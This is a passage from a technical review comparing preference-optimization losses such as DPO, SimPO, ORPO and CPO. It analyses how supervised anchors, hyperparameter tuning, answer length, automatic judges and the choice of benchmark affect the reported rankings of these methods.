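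The likelihood of the chosen responses stayed stable, but the likelihood of correct answers on the tests fell. On the uncompressed model, the typical token of a correct answer kept 86% of its original probability in extraction, 35% in JSON calls and 23% in routing. An anchor acts directly only on the text in its supervised term. JSON calls lost nearly as much likelihood as routing but far less accuracy, so likelihood was again an imprecise guide to performance.

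Most of the drop in routing accuracy came before the margin reached 3. At that point, almost 20% of the answers were not valid labels. The model often invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. The share of invalid labels later fell to 11%, while the share of valid but wrong labels rose from 15% early in training to 26% at the end. Final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77% across the eight runs.

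Strict scoring could have made the model appear to lose its extraction skill when it hadn't. Midway through training, extraction accuracy was 62% under exact matching but 99% when Yuan also accepted "1" in place of "Item 1". Strict scoring doesn't explain the decline in routing, because most of the final errors were valid labels for the wrong category.

It is unclear why routing suffered most. A lack of examples alone doesn't explain it, because the preference data included no extraction examples either. Yuan suggests that training on long analytical answers interferes most with a task that requires a single short label. Extraction may have survived because at least half of its test items involved company and section combinations that also appeared in the filings used for the preference data. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

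The study cannot show whether the anchor helped or hurt, because every run included it. Without the anchor, routing might have collapsed completely, or it might have survived, since the supervised term trains the model to write long analytical answers. Testing this would take one run with the preference loss alone and another with the supervised loss alone. Yuan acknowledges that the preference-only run is missing but still advises practitioners to consider a supervised term. That advice has to rest on other evidence, such as the experiment in which adding a supervised term to SimPO recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy on GSM8K.

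### ORPO and DPO outside the training domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared an anchored loss with plain DPO. They trained models on one domain and tested them on another, for example training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. The table gives the share of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries that GPT-5-nano preferred to a human-written reference, first for Reddit posts and then for news. For the second row, a larger model wrote the chosen news summaries, and the rejected ones were the original human-written summaries.

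| Training data | Supervised training only | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit preferences | 59.6 / 36.1 | 61.0 / 35.3 | 89.9 / 58.1 |
| Synthetic news preferences | 95.7 / 83.4 | 96.8 / 82.4 | 95.8 / 78.5 |

With the Reddit data, ORPO's score dropped by 25.7 points between domains and DPO's by 31.8. ORPO's smaller drop is not an advantage, because DPO scored much higher in both domains. ORPO's scores are close to those of supervised training in both rows, as expected from a loss that is mostly a supervised term. ORPO was therefore a weak choice with the Reddit data but slightly better than DPO when the chosen summaries were very good examples of the target task.

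ORPO also kept the summaries more varied than DPO did. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much they differed in meaning, where zero means all are alike. Supervised training on the Reddit data scored 0.46, ORPO 0.32 and DPO 0.24. This order fits DPO's tendency to exaggerate differences between chosen and rejected responses. But the data mattered more than the loss. With the synthetic news pairs, diversity fell to 0.07 or 0.08 under every method trained on a fixed dataset, including ORPO.

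ORPO preserved safety better than DPO in one setting. Karouzos and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on a larger model's answers to prompts about violence, then used a moderation tool to flag unsafe responses. After supervised training, 95.6% of responses to such prompts were safe. Further training with DPO on synthetic pairs lowered this to 63.1%, while ORPO kept it above 95%. DPO caused no such loss on Llama.

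The supervised term may explain why ORPO preserved the safe behavior, since it kept training the model on the larger model's answers. But KTO, which has no supervised term, also stayed above 95%, so an anchor was not necessary. ORPO's advantage also disappeared when the models learned directly from human preferences about cybercrime, without earlier supervised training. After this training, about 43% of OLMo's responses to violence prompts were safe under ORPO, compared with 58% under DPO and 76% under KTO. The chosen response in that dataset is only the safer of two and may itself be harmful, so imitating it is risky.

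## How far do the rankings depend on tuning?

Many of the close rankings depend on tuning, but tuning has not changed the main result on chat. In the two most thorough hyperparameter searches, plain DPO and SimPO still beat most of the anchored losses. Neither search included DPO+NLL, the simplest anchored loss.

### One number, many strengths

Anchor weights from different papers are not comparable, even when the papers use the same symbol. The largest discrepancy arises because some studies sum the supervised term over the response's tokens and others average it. For a 200-token response, the sum is 200 times the average.

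DPOP's $\lambda$ has a similar problem, since Cho and colleagues include a factor $\beta$ that Chen and colleagues leave out. Their $\lambda$ of 0.5 is equivalent to 5 in Cho's formula when $\beta$ is 0.1, but to 50 when $\beta$ is 0.01, the other value they searched.

In ORPO, $\lambda$ multiplies the preference part of the loss, so raising it weakens the anchor. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that some codebases call this weight "beta", but uses $\beta$ for the factor that scales the log-odds inside the sigmoid. A "$\beta=0.1$" reported for an ORPO run could therefore be either parameter.

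Changing $\beta$ also changes the relative strength of an anchor with a fixed weight. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO worked best on Llama-3.1-8B with $\beta=0.003$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.003 makes DPO's initial gradient about 33 times smaller, so a supervised term with a fixed weight becomes stronger relative to it by the same factor.

The last column below compares the main studies by the ratio of the anchor's upward push on the chosen response to the preference loss's upward push at the start of training. The figures assume 200-token responses that start equally likely and, for ORPO, a typical token probability of 0.4. For DPOP, they apply once the chosen response has dropped below its reference probability.

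| Study | Loss | Published weight | Sum or average | Relative push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | DPO+NLL | 0.005, times $\beta$ | Sum | 0.01 |
| Chen and colleagues | SimPO+NLL | 0.1 to 0.5 | Average | 0.02 to 0.4 |
| *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* | DPO+NLL | 1 | Average | 0.1 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | ORPO | 1, on the preference part | Average | 1.2 |
| Yuan | Length-normalized DPO+NLL | 0.5 | Average | 2 |
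| *RainbowPO* | Length-normalized DPO+NLL | 0.1 | Probably sum | 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | ORPO | 0.1 to 0.25, on the preference part | Average | 5 to 12 |
| Cho and colleagues | DPO+NLL | 1 | Sum | 20 |
| Meng and colleagues | CPO | 1 | Sum | 20 or more |
| Cho and colleagues | DPOP | 5, times $\beta$ | – | 5 |
| Chen and colleagues | DPOP | 0.1 to 0.5 | – | 1 to 50 |

A published weight of 1 can thus make the anchor's initial push anywhere from a tenth to 20 times as strong as the preference loss's. But initial strength doesn't perfectly predict results: SimPO+NLL has one of the weakest anchors here and still usually scored below SimPO. One reason may be that SimPO's push fades quickly when $\beta$ is large. With $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=0.5$, once the typical chosen token is 1.65 times as likely as the typical rejected one, an anchor with a weight of 0.5 pushes more than four times as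 hard as the preference loss.

Two recent open recipes list no supervised term. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 1B with length-normalized DPO for one epoch on 378,301 pairs, using $\beta=5$ and a learning rate of 2.5e-6, according to *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026). For a 200-token response, that $\beta$ corresponds to 0.025 in plain DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the same $\beta$ and number of epochs for OLMo 3 7B, with a learning rate of 1e-6.

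A configuration setting can also add an anchor that the method's name does not indicate. The same sycophancy paper sets "cpo-alpha" to 0 for its SimPO run and to 1 for its run of IPO, the squared-loss variant of DPO. In TRL, a widely used training library, that setting is the weight of a supervised term, so the IPO run may have included an anchor.

### Moving the supervised term to an earlier stage

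Gorbatovski and colleagues asked whether ORPO needs its supervised term during preference training. They also tested ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), a related method whose preference loss scores each response separately. Both methods normally start from a base model and train on the supervised and preference losses together.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback in three ways. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

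| | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| Both losses together, from the base model | 14.8 / 8.4 | 14.5 / 7.5 |
| Supervised stage, then the preference part alone | 24.1 / 15.3 | 16.4 / 10.6 |
| Supervised stage, then both losses together | 13.4 / 7.7 | 11.4 / 7.5 |

ORPO matched DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and came close on Arena-Hard when its supervised term was moved to a separate stage. After the same supervised stage, DPO scored 23.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.5 on Arena-Hard. The supervised stage alone gave a score of only 6.7 on AlpacaEval 2.

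The last two rows are among the cleanest tests of an anchor so far, because they share a starting model and data. Keeping the supervised term during preference training lowered ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points and ASFT's by 5.0. The test puts the anchor at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the model had already trained on the same chosen responses and had little left to learn from them. A lighter anchor might also have done better, since the best $\lambda$ in the runs from the base model was 1, the largest value searched and therefore the lightest anchor.

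ORPO without its supervised term is no longer an anchored loss. It depends only on the ratio of the two responses' odds, so it can improve while both become less likely. ASFT still has an anchor, because its preference part simplifies to

$$-\log p(y_w)-\log\big(1-p(y_l)\big),$$

with $p$ as in ORPO's loss. The first term is itself a supervised loss, which may be why ASFT gained less from the change.

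The researchers then added $\beta$ to the ORPO and ASFT losses and tuned it, this time after a supervised stage on UltraChat, a different dataset. This raised ORPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.46 points and ASFT's by 8.27. On Reddit summaries, ORPO's win rate rose by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4.

ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score rose 13.45 points, from 14.8 with the original method to 28.25 with the tuned two-stage version. Moving the supervised term into its own stage added 9.3 points, tuning $\beta$ added 3.46, and changing the supervised dataset added 0.7. When the supervised stage used only 5 to 10 percent of UltraChat, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 examples, the methods still reached at least 95% of the scores they had with the full dataset.

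### What survived the search

Gorbatovski and colleagues then compared eight losses, each with at least six values of $\beta$ and usually four learning rates. The table shows five of the losses, with ORPO and ASFT in their two-stage versions. The chat scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama models. The mathematics scores are averages over six test sets for Qwen2.5 models trained on UltraInteract.

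| | Chat, 3B | Chat, 8B | Chat, 8B, mean of best three runs | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Most of the advantages over DPO claimed in earlier papers disappeared. At 8B, SimPO led DPO by less than one point, about the standard error of each score. Meng and colleagues had found a lead of 3.8 points in a similar setup, Llama-3-Base. ORPO's best run scored highest, but the average of its best three runs fell below DPO's.

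DPO may have improved further with a higher learning rate, because its best learning rate at 8B was the highest in the search. Its best $\beta$ of 0.003 was below 0.01, the lowest value Chen and colleagues tried. Studies with a similar lower limit on $\beta$ may have underestimated DPO.

After tuning, Cal-DPO scored slightly lower than DPO in mathematics at 7B and 1.8 points lower at 14B, although it had beaten DPO on competition problems in the study by Sun and colleagues. The two methods were nearly equal on GSM8K at both sizes, and most of the gap at 14B came from harder test sets. SimPO also trailed DPO in mathematics, by 1.3 points at each size, despite a search over eleven or more values of $\beta$. Its best value, 20, was the largest in the search, so a larger one might have helped.

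Excessive anchoring is unlikely to explain Cal-DPO's deficit on chat, because tuning left it almost unanchored. Its best $\beta$ at 8B was 0.0003, which makes the anchor even weaker than it is at 0.001, the value Xiao and colleagues typically used. When the rejected response's log-ratio is −100 and the chosen one's is zero, the upward push on the chosen response is only 1.06 times the downward push on the rejected one, compared with 1.25 times at 0.001.

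Gorbatovski and colleagues offer a different explanation. DPO, SimPO and two-stage ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise losses, which treat each response's score separately. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but generally changes a pointwise one. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to adjust the overall score level for each prompt, and it keeps updating the model on pairs it already ranks correctly.

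To compare pairwise and pointwise losses, one experiment used each of two scoring formulas in both. In mathematics, the pairwise version led by 0.2 and 0.3 points at 7B and by 2.4 and 0.9 points at 14B. In a toy experiment with small neural networks, pairwise losses did better only at intermediate network sizes. The smallest networks could not do the task well with either loss, and the largest could do it with both.

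If this explanation is right, it is relevant to every anchor, because keeping the chosen response likely makes the loss depend on the level of that response's score as well as on the difference between the chosen and rejected scores. However, the study did not test DPO+NLL or DPOP, and a loss with a lightly weighted supervised term would depend on the level far less than ASFT does.

### Similar peaks, different odds of reaching them

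The best run from a search shows what a method can do, but not what to expect from only a few runs. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, examined the full range of results for DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO. They trained Phi-3 Medium on one set of safety and helpfulness preferences, tested it on prompts from another set, and scored the answers with a reward model. The project took about 86,000 GPU hours.

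The best runs of the three methods earned similar rewards. The best DPO model had an average reward of 1.6, and the best length-normalized DPO and SimPO models scored 0.3% and 2.7% higher. In direct comparisons, the best SimPO model beat the best DPO model on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%.

DPO's results dropped faster away from its best settings. At the 75th percentile of each method's runs, DPO won only 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO, and many DPO runs barely improved on the supervised model they started from. The two length-normalized methods averaged better results across their settings. This fits with *RainbowPO*, which found that length normalization improved DPO, but adding a supervised term on top of it made results worse.

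The percentiles partly reflect which settings the researchers chose to include. They tested DPO with $\beta$ as high as 0.5, and it might have looked more reliable over a narrower range. They also tested 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO but only five values of $\beta$ for DPO, so SimPO had more chances to reach a high top score. They tested no anchored variant, so it is still unclear whether anchors make good settings easier to find. They might, since Chen and colleagues found the unanchored losses especially sensitive to the learning rate.

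### SimPO's two settings

SimPO's results depend on $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together. Because the target gap per token is $\gamma/\beta$, the same $\gamma$ can set a modest target with one $\beta$ and an impossible one with another. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B with three values of $\gamma$ on "low-gap" data, where the chosen and rejected responses are close in quality, and on "high-gap" data, where they are further apart. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4.

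| | $\gamma=6$ | $\gamma=3$ | $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap data, $\beta=2$ | 3.2 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| High-gap data, $\beta=10$ | 31.5 | 30.7 | 30.2 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that $\gamma$ matters much more on low-gap data, but $\beta$ also differed between the rows. The run that collapsed had a $\gamma/\beta$ ratio of 3, which means that a typical chosen token must be 20 times as likely as a rejected one to meet the target. On the high-gap data, the ratio never exceeded 0.6. An unreachable target explains the collapse at least as well as the type of data does. It also strengthens the suspicion that Li's setting for SimPO, a ratio of 5, could not work.

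The best settings vary widely even when the ratio is reasonable. In the searches by Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO's best $\beta$ was 0.5 for Reddit summaries, 1 or 2 for chat and 20 for mathematics. The best $\gamma/\beta$ was 0.8 for the 7B mathematics model and 0.05 for the 14B one, on the same data.

$\beta$ rescales the gradient, but it also multiplies the log-probability gap inside the sigmoid and so determines which pairs still affect training. With $\gamma=0$ and a gap of 0.5 per token, a pair's weight in the gradient is 15% of its value at a gap of zero when $\beta=5$, and about 1% when $\beta=10$. Fan and colleagues describe this as filtering out pairs that the model already separates well. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) are therefore mistaken when they argue, in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, that $\gamma$ is the setting that matters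 because $\beta$ only rescales the gradient.

DPO has only one of these settings, $\beta$, but its results are sensitive to it too. Liao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Base with several values of $\beta$, and only 0.01 did fairly well on MT-Bench. With some of the other values, the model scored lower than it had before training. Earlier results quoted by Fan and colleagues show that the best value depends on the data. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on low-gap data but raised it from 7% to 31% on high-gap data.

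### What a fair comparison has to tune

A weak DPO baseline can make an anchored loss look good. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues found DPO two to three points ahead of CPO and ORPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Fan and colleagues report the opposite order on the same test, with 20.3 for DPO, 26.2 for CPO and 24.0 for ORPO. Most of the reversal comes from DPO's score, which is 6.5 points lower than in Meng and colleagues' results. In Fan and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, however, DPO leads CPO and ORPO by 9 to 14 points, which ordinary variation in tuning can't easily explain.

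Readers can also mistake repeated scores for independent confirmation. Liao and colleagues say they tuned every baseline extensively, but their AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO and SimPO match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal in all four setups. Liao and colleagues probably reused the published numbers or models.

A fair comparison would tune the learning rate, $\beta$, the anchor's weight and the length of training for each method. Training length can change the ranking. SquaredPO, for example, beat DPO only in the longer runs. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) varies the learning rate and the number of updates for its own losses, but compares the results with a single DPO run.

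| Anchored losses in the comparison | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Anchor weight | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPOP and SimPO+NLL, Chen and colleagues | 8 values | 2 or 3 values | 3 values | 1 epoch |
| ORPO and ASFT from the base model, Gorbatovski and colleagues | 3 values | Not in the loss | 4 values | 1 or 2 epochs |
| Cal-DPO, Gorbatovski and colleagues | 4 values | 6 or more values | Set by $\beta$ | 1 epoch |
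| CPO, Meng and colleagues | 4 values | Several values | Fixed at 1 | Fixed |
| ORPO, DPOP, Cal-DPO and CPO, Li | 1 value | Defaults | Defaults | 3 epochs |

In most of the other comparisons, tuning was less even or less fully reported. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* reports hyperparameter searches for only some of its methods, as do Im and colleagues. Pang and colleagues give no settings for their anchored losses.

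Each method should also get the same number of runs. Suppose every configuration of a method is equally good and each score has an independent random error of 0.8 points. The best of 8 runs then overstates the method's quality by about 1.1 points on average, and the best of 24 by about 1.6. An extra hyperparameter, such as an anchor weight, therefore gives a method a small advantage if it leads to more runs and researchers report only the best one. Anchored losses had this advantage in the search by Chen and colleagues but still mostly lost on chat.

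## How far do the rankings depend on answer length, judge and benchmark?

On AlpacaEval 2, methods that add a supervised term to the loss score lower than plain DPO even after correcting for answer length. They also score lower with a newer judge, at least on Llama. SimPO's lead over DPO is less secure, since it disappeared when another group scored some of the same models with GPT-4.1. The choice of benchmark can matter even more, as CPO beats DPO on some tests and loses badly on others.

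### Do anchors make answers longer?

Plain DPO often makes answers longer. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO models' answers were longer on average than both the chosen and the rejected responses in their training data, especially at small $\beta$. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports length increases of 10% to 40%.

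One likely cause is that DPO adds up log-probabilities over tokens, as *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out. If training raises the log-probability of every token in a chosen response by 0.01, then at $\beta=0.1$ the implicit reward rises by 0.4 for a 400-token response but by only 0.1 for a 100-token one. Training can therefore lower the loss more easily when the chosen response is long.

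In theory, a supervised term should counteract this. If it sums over tokens, it pulls answers toward the length of the chosen responses. If it averages over each response's tokens, its minimum is at

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{|y|},$$

where $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen responses. This favors short answers. If half of the chosen responses have 200 tokens and half have 400, the averaged term pulls the model toward writing the short kind two thirds of the time.

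The measured lengths don't show such a consistent effect. Meng and colleagues report these average answer lengths, in characters, on AlpacaEval 2. The last four losses contain a supervised term.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 914 | 1,676 | 1,082 | 1,920 |
| DPO | 1,477 | 1,808 | 1,585 | 1,883 |
| SimPO | 1,868 | 2,193 | 1,795 | 1,825 |
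| CPO | 1,827 | 3,245 | 2,495 | 2,166 |
| ORPO | 1,475 | 2,022 | 1,628 | 1,888 |
| SLiC-HF | 1,525 | 2,088 | 1,540 | 1,977 |
| RRHF | 1,630 | 1,927 | 1,186 | 1,805 |

ORPO's answers were within 3% of DPO's length in three setups and 12% longer in the fourth. RRHF's ranged from 25% shorter than DPO's to 10% longer. Only CPO's were longer than DPO's in all four setups, by 15% to 79%. The preference data seem to affect length at least as much as the loss does. DPO lengthened answers by about half in the Base setups but hardly at all in the Instruct ones. Meng and colleagues note that the Mistral-Base preference data have a strong length bias, while the two answers in each Mistral-Instruct pair are of similar length.

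CPO's long answers on Mistral-Instruct are hard to explain. CPO probably didn't pick up the length by imitating the chosen responses, because the starting model wrote those and its answers are only about half as long as CPO's. The lack of length normalization doesn't explain it either, since SimPO without normalization averaged only 2,067 characters on the same model. On Mistral-Base, unnormalized SimPO wrote longer answers than CPO, averaging 2,345 characters to CPO's 1,827. If unnormalized SimPO stands in for CPO without its supervised term, that term lengthened answers on Mistral-Instruct and shortened them on Mistral-Base. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) also disputes that summing log-probabilities must cause long answers, since its summed loss produced some of the shortest answers in its comparison.

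There is less evidence for the anchors designed for DPO. Xiao and colleagues say that Cal-DPO outperforms supervised training and DPO, and that both tend to produce longer responses than Cal-DPO. The claim about the length of supervised training's responses is odd, because their starting model seems to be the Mistral-Base model in the table above, which wrote the shortest answers of all.

### Inferring length from win rates

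When a paper omits answer lengths, the gap between the raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 can give a clue to them. The controlled rate, introduced by *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), comes from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the question, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The regression is then used to estimate how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. According to *RainbowPO*, length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. That correlation covers models of widely varying strength, so it is weaker evidence about small differences between variants of one model.

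In the results of Meng and colleagues, the gap between raw and length-controlled rates closely tracks answer length. Every model whose answers averaged fewer than 1,950 characters scores higher with length control, and every model above 2,030 scores higher without it. Among the models above 2,030, CPO on Mistral-Instruct has the largest gap, with 28.8 raw and 23.8 controlled. SimPO on Mistral-Instruct also has a higher raw rate, with 34.8 raw and 32.1 controlled, which contradicts the paper's statement that SimPO consistently scores higher with length control.

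Pang and colleagues claim that MixDPO's supervised phase counteracts the tendency to write overly long answers, and they cite its better length-controlled win rate as evidence. But that rate estimates how often a model would win if answers were equally long, so shorter answers alone should not raise it. If the doubtful raw figure is right, MixDPO's win rates of 36.7% raw and 14.4% length-controlled suggest that its answers are unusually long.

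The supervised phase may not have caused that gap either. SelectiveDPO, another method in their comparison, discards difficult pairs and uses no supervised loss, yet it scored 30.4 raw and 8.9 controlled, a gap of nearly the same size. When Pang and colleagues applied the supervised loss to half of the dataset, the gap reversed, with scores of 2.6 raw and 3.8 controlled. This fits their claim better, but the model had also lost all the benefit of preference training.

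The untuned Llama-3-Base model gives a further reason for doubt. Its controlled rate was higher than its raw rate in the original SimPO results (6.2 against 4.6) but lower in those of Pang and colleagues (3.7 against 10.2), who generated all the answers afresh. The Llama models may have produced much longer text this time, perhaps because they failed to stop. A new judge that favoured short answers could also have this effect on a model that writes short ones, but that seems less likely because the untuned Mistral model writes even shorter answers, and its controlled rate stayed above its raw rate with the new judge. Only the measured lengths could settle whether the supervised phase shortened the answers.

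### The same models with a newer judge

Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score models that Meng and colleagues had trained and published. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from both papers. R-DPO is DPO with a penalty on length differences.

| | Mistral-Base, GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral-Base, GPT-4.1 | Llama-3-Base, GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-3-Base, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
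| Starting model | 8.4 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 5.1 | 18.2 | 9.4 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 4.3 | 22.0 | 6.8 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 6.9 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 4.0 | 12.3 | 4.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 4.4 | 12.1 | 5.2 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the ranking on Llama was SimPO, DPO, R-DPO, CPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF, with the last three almost level. With GPT-4.1, it was DPO, R-DPO, SimPO, ORPO, SLiC-HF and CPO. CPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF, the three losses with a supervised term, ranked below both DPO and SimPO under both judges. On Mistral, SimPO fell from first place with GPT-4 Turbo to just below ORPO and SLiC-HF with GPT-4.1, though all the GPT-4.1 scores were very close.

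How much of this comes from the sample of questions? For a win rate $p$ measured on 805 questions, the standard error is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{805}},$$

or 0.8 points at a win rate of 5% and 1.4 points at 20%. Take the Mistral models under GPT-4.1, where DPO leads SimPO by 5.14 to 4.30. Pang and colleagues report standard errors of 0.75 and 0.80. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

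$$\sqrt{0.75^2+0.80^2}\approx 1.10.$$

DPO's lead of 0.84 is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance. A lead of this size would need about 5,500 questions to reach two standard errors. Since both models answer the same questions, a paired test would be somewhat more sensitive, but it requires the verdict on each question.

SimPO's original lead of 6.4 points is about four standard errors, but DPO's lead of 2.6 points on Llama under GPT-4.1 is only 1.5. The re-scoring therefore gives little reason to think DPO is better than SimPO, but good reason to doubt that SimPO's large lead holds for every judge. There is stronger evidence that the anchored losses do worse than DPO. In Pang and colleagues' comparison on Llama, DPO leads Cal-DPO by 4.8 points, or about three standard errors. None of these standard errors include the variation between training runs.

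The two sets of scores differ in more than the judge, because the Llama answers seem to have changed too. Arena-Hard is a partial check on the judge's effect. Its standard setting always picks the most likely next token, which leaves less room for differences in how the two groups generated answers. SimPO's lead over DPO shrank there too, from 7.5 points to −0.2 on Llama and from 6.2 to 1.2 on Mistral, so the judge probably mattered. But SimPO kept a lead of four to five points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-Instruct under both judges, so the switch to GPT-4.1 does not always reduce SimPO's lead.

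### One method on four benchmarks

CPO's ranking can depend heavily on the benchmark. The scores below come from Meng and colleagues. The Llama models were trained on pairs ranked by ArmoRM.

| | Mistral-Instruct: CPO | DPO | SimPO | Llama-3-Instruct: CPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 23.8 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 28.8 | 24.9 | 34.8 | 36.4 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
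| Arena-Hard | 22.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 35.2 | 36.5 |
| MT-Bench | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| GSM8K | 38.7 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 67.8 | 54.5 | 55.7 |

With Mistral-Instruct, CPO ranks first on Arena-Hard but last on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO leads DPO by 3.9 points before the length correction and trails it by 3.0 points after. The Arena-Hard scores here are not corrected for length, although the benchmark now has a length-controlled setting, which *Triple Preference Optimization* used.

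On Llama, CPO scores lower than DPO on both versions of AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, but 13 points higher on GSM8K. Based on this table, CPO could be a reasonable choice for arithmetic but not for a chatbot.

MT-Bench is the least informative of the four. On Llama, CPO scores 0.2 points higher than both DPO and SimPO on MT-Bench, but on AlpacaEval 2 with length control it scores 14 points lower than DPO and 20 lower than SimPO. If the standard deviation between questions is, say, 2 points, an average over MT-Bench's 80 questions has a standard error of about 0.22, which is larger than most of the differences between methods on this benchmark.

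### What sways an automatic judge

Correcting for length cannot remove every irrelevant influence on a judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pairs of answers with the same content. In one test, one answer used markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) and the other was plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. It ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

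Models might prefer formatted answers because they are easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is very small, but the gap is large for most of the models.

Length had less consistent effects. When one answer was about 2.8 times as long but added no information, Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models preferred it, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as high as 0.14, so neither score is clearly different from zero. All five judges usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was cut off.

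The newest judges are less sensitive to answer order than older ones. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two from 2024. For the 2026 models, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the question did, compared with 37 more for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 more for GPT-4o.

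GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored answers with redundant padding, but all five 2026 models were biased against the better answer when it was padded, even though the instructions said to ignore length. This bias may be partly justified, since repetitive text is worse to read. An emotional tone or an invented citation still affected their verdicts as much as it had affected those of the older judges.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which output a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. These models cost far less than ordinary language-model judges, so they are attractive for large comparisons of training methods. But all eight had a position bias, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

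These results make it harder to assume that old rankings will hold under new judges. Neither study tested GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4.1, the judges used for the AlpacaEval 2 scores above. If GPT-4 Turbo rewarded CPO's long answers on Arena-Hard, a judge from 2026 might penalize them, at least where the extra text is redundant. AlpacaEval 2's length correction could adapt to this change because it estimates the effect of length from the judge's verdicts, but it would not correct for formatting.

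Formatting could favor the unanchored methods. Plain DPO amplified section headings in the test by Geng and colleagues, and if it also amplifies markdown, it may win comparisons without giving better answers. Meng and colleagues illustrate SimPO's advantage over DPO with one pair of answers, and they praise the SimPO answer for its hierarchical structure. The DPO answer covers similar points in a flat list. Judging both models' answers again with the formatting removed would show how much of the advantage comes from style.

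Human votes provide some support for SimPO. On Chatbot Arena, SimPO training moved Gemma-2-9B from 36th to 25th place, then the highest rank for any model under 10 billion parameters. But style can also sway people, and the votes compared SimPO with the starting model, not with DPO or an anchored variant.
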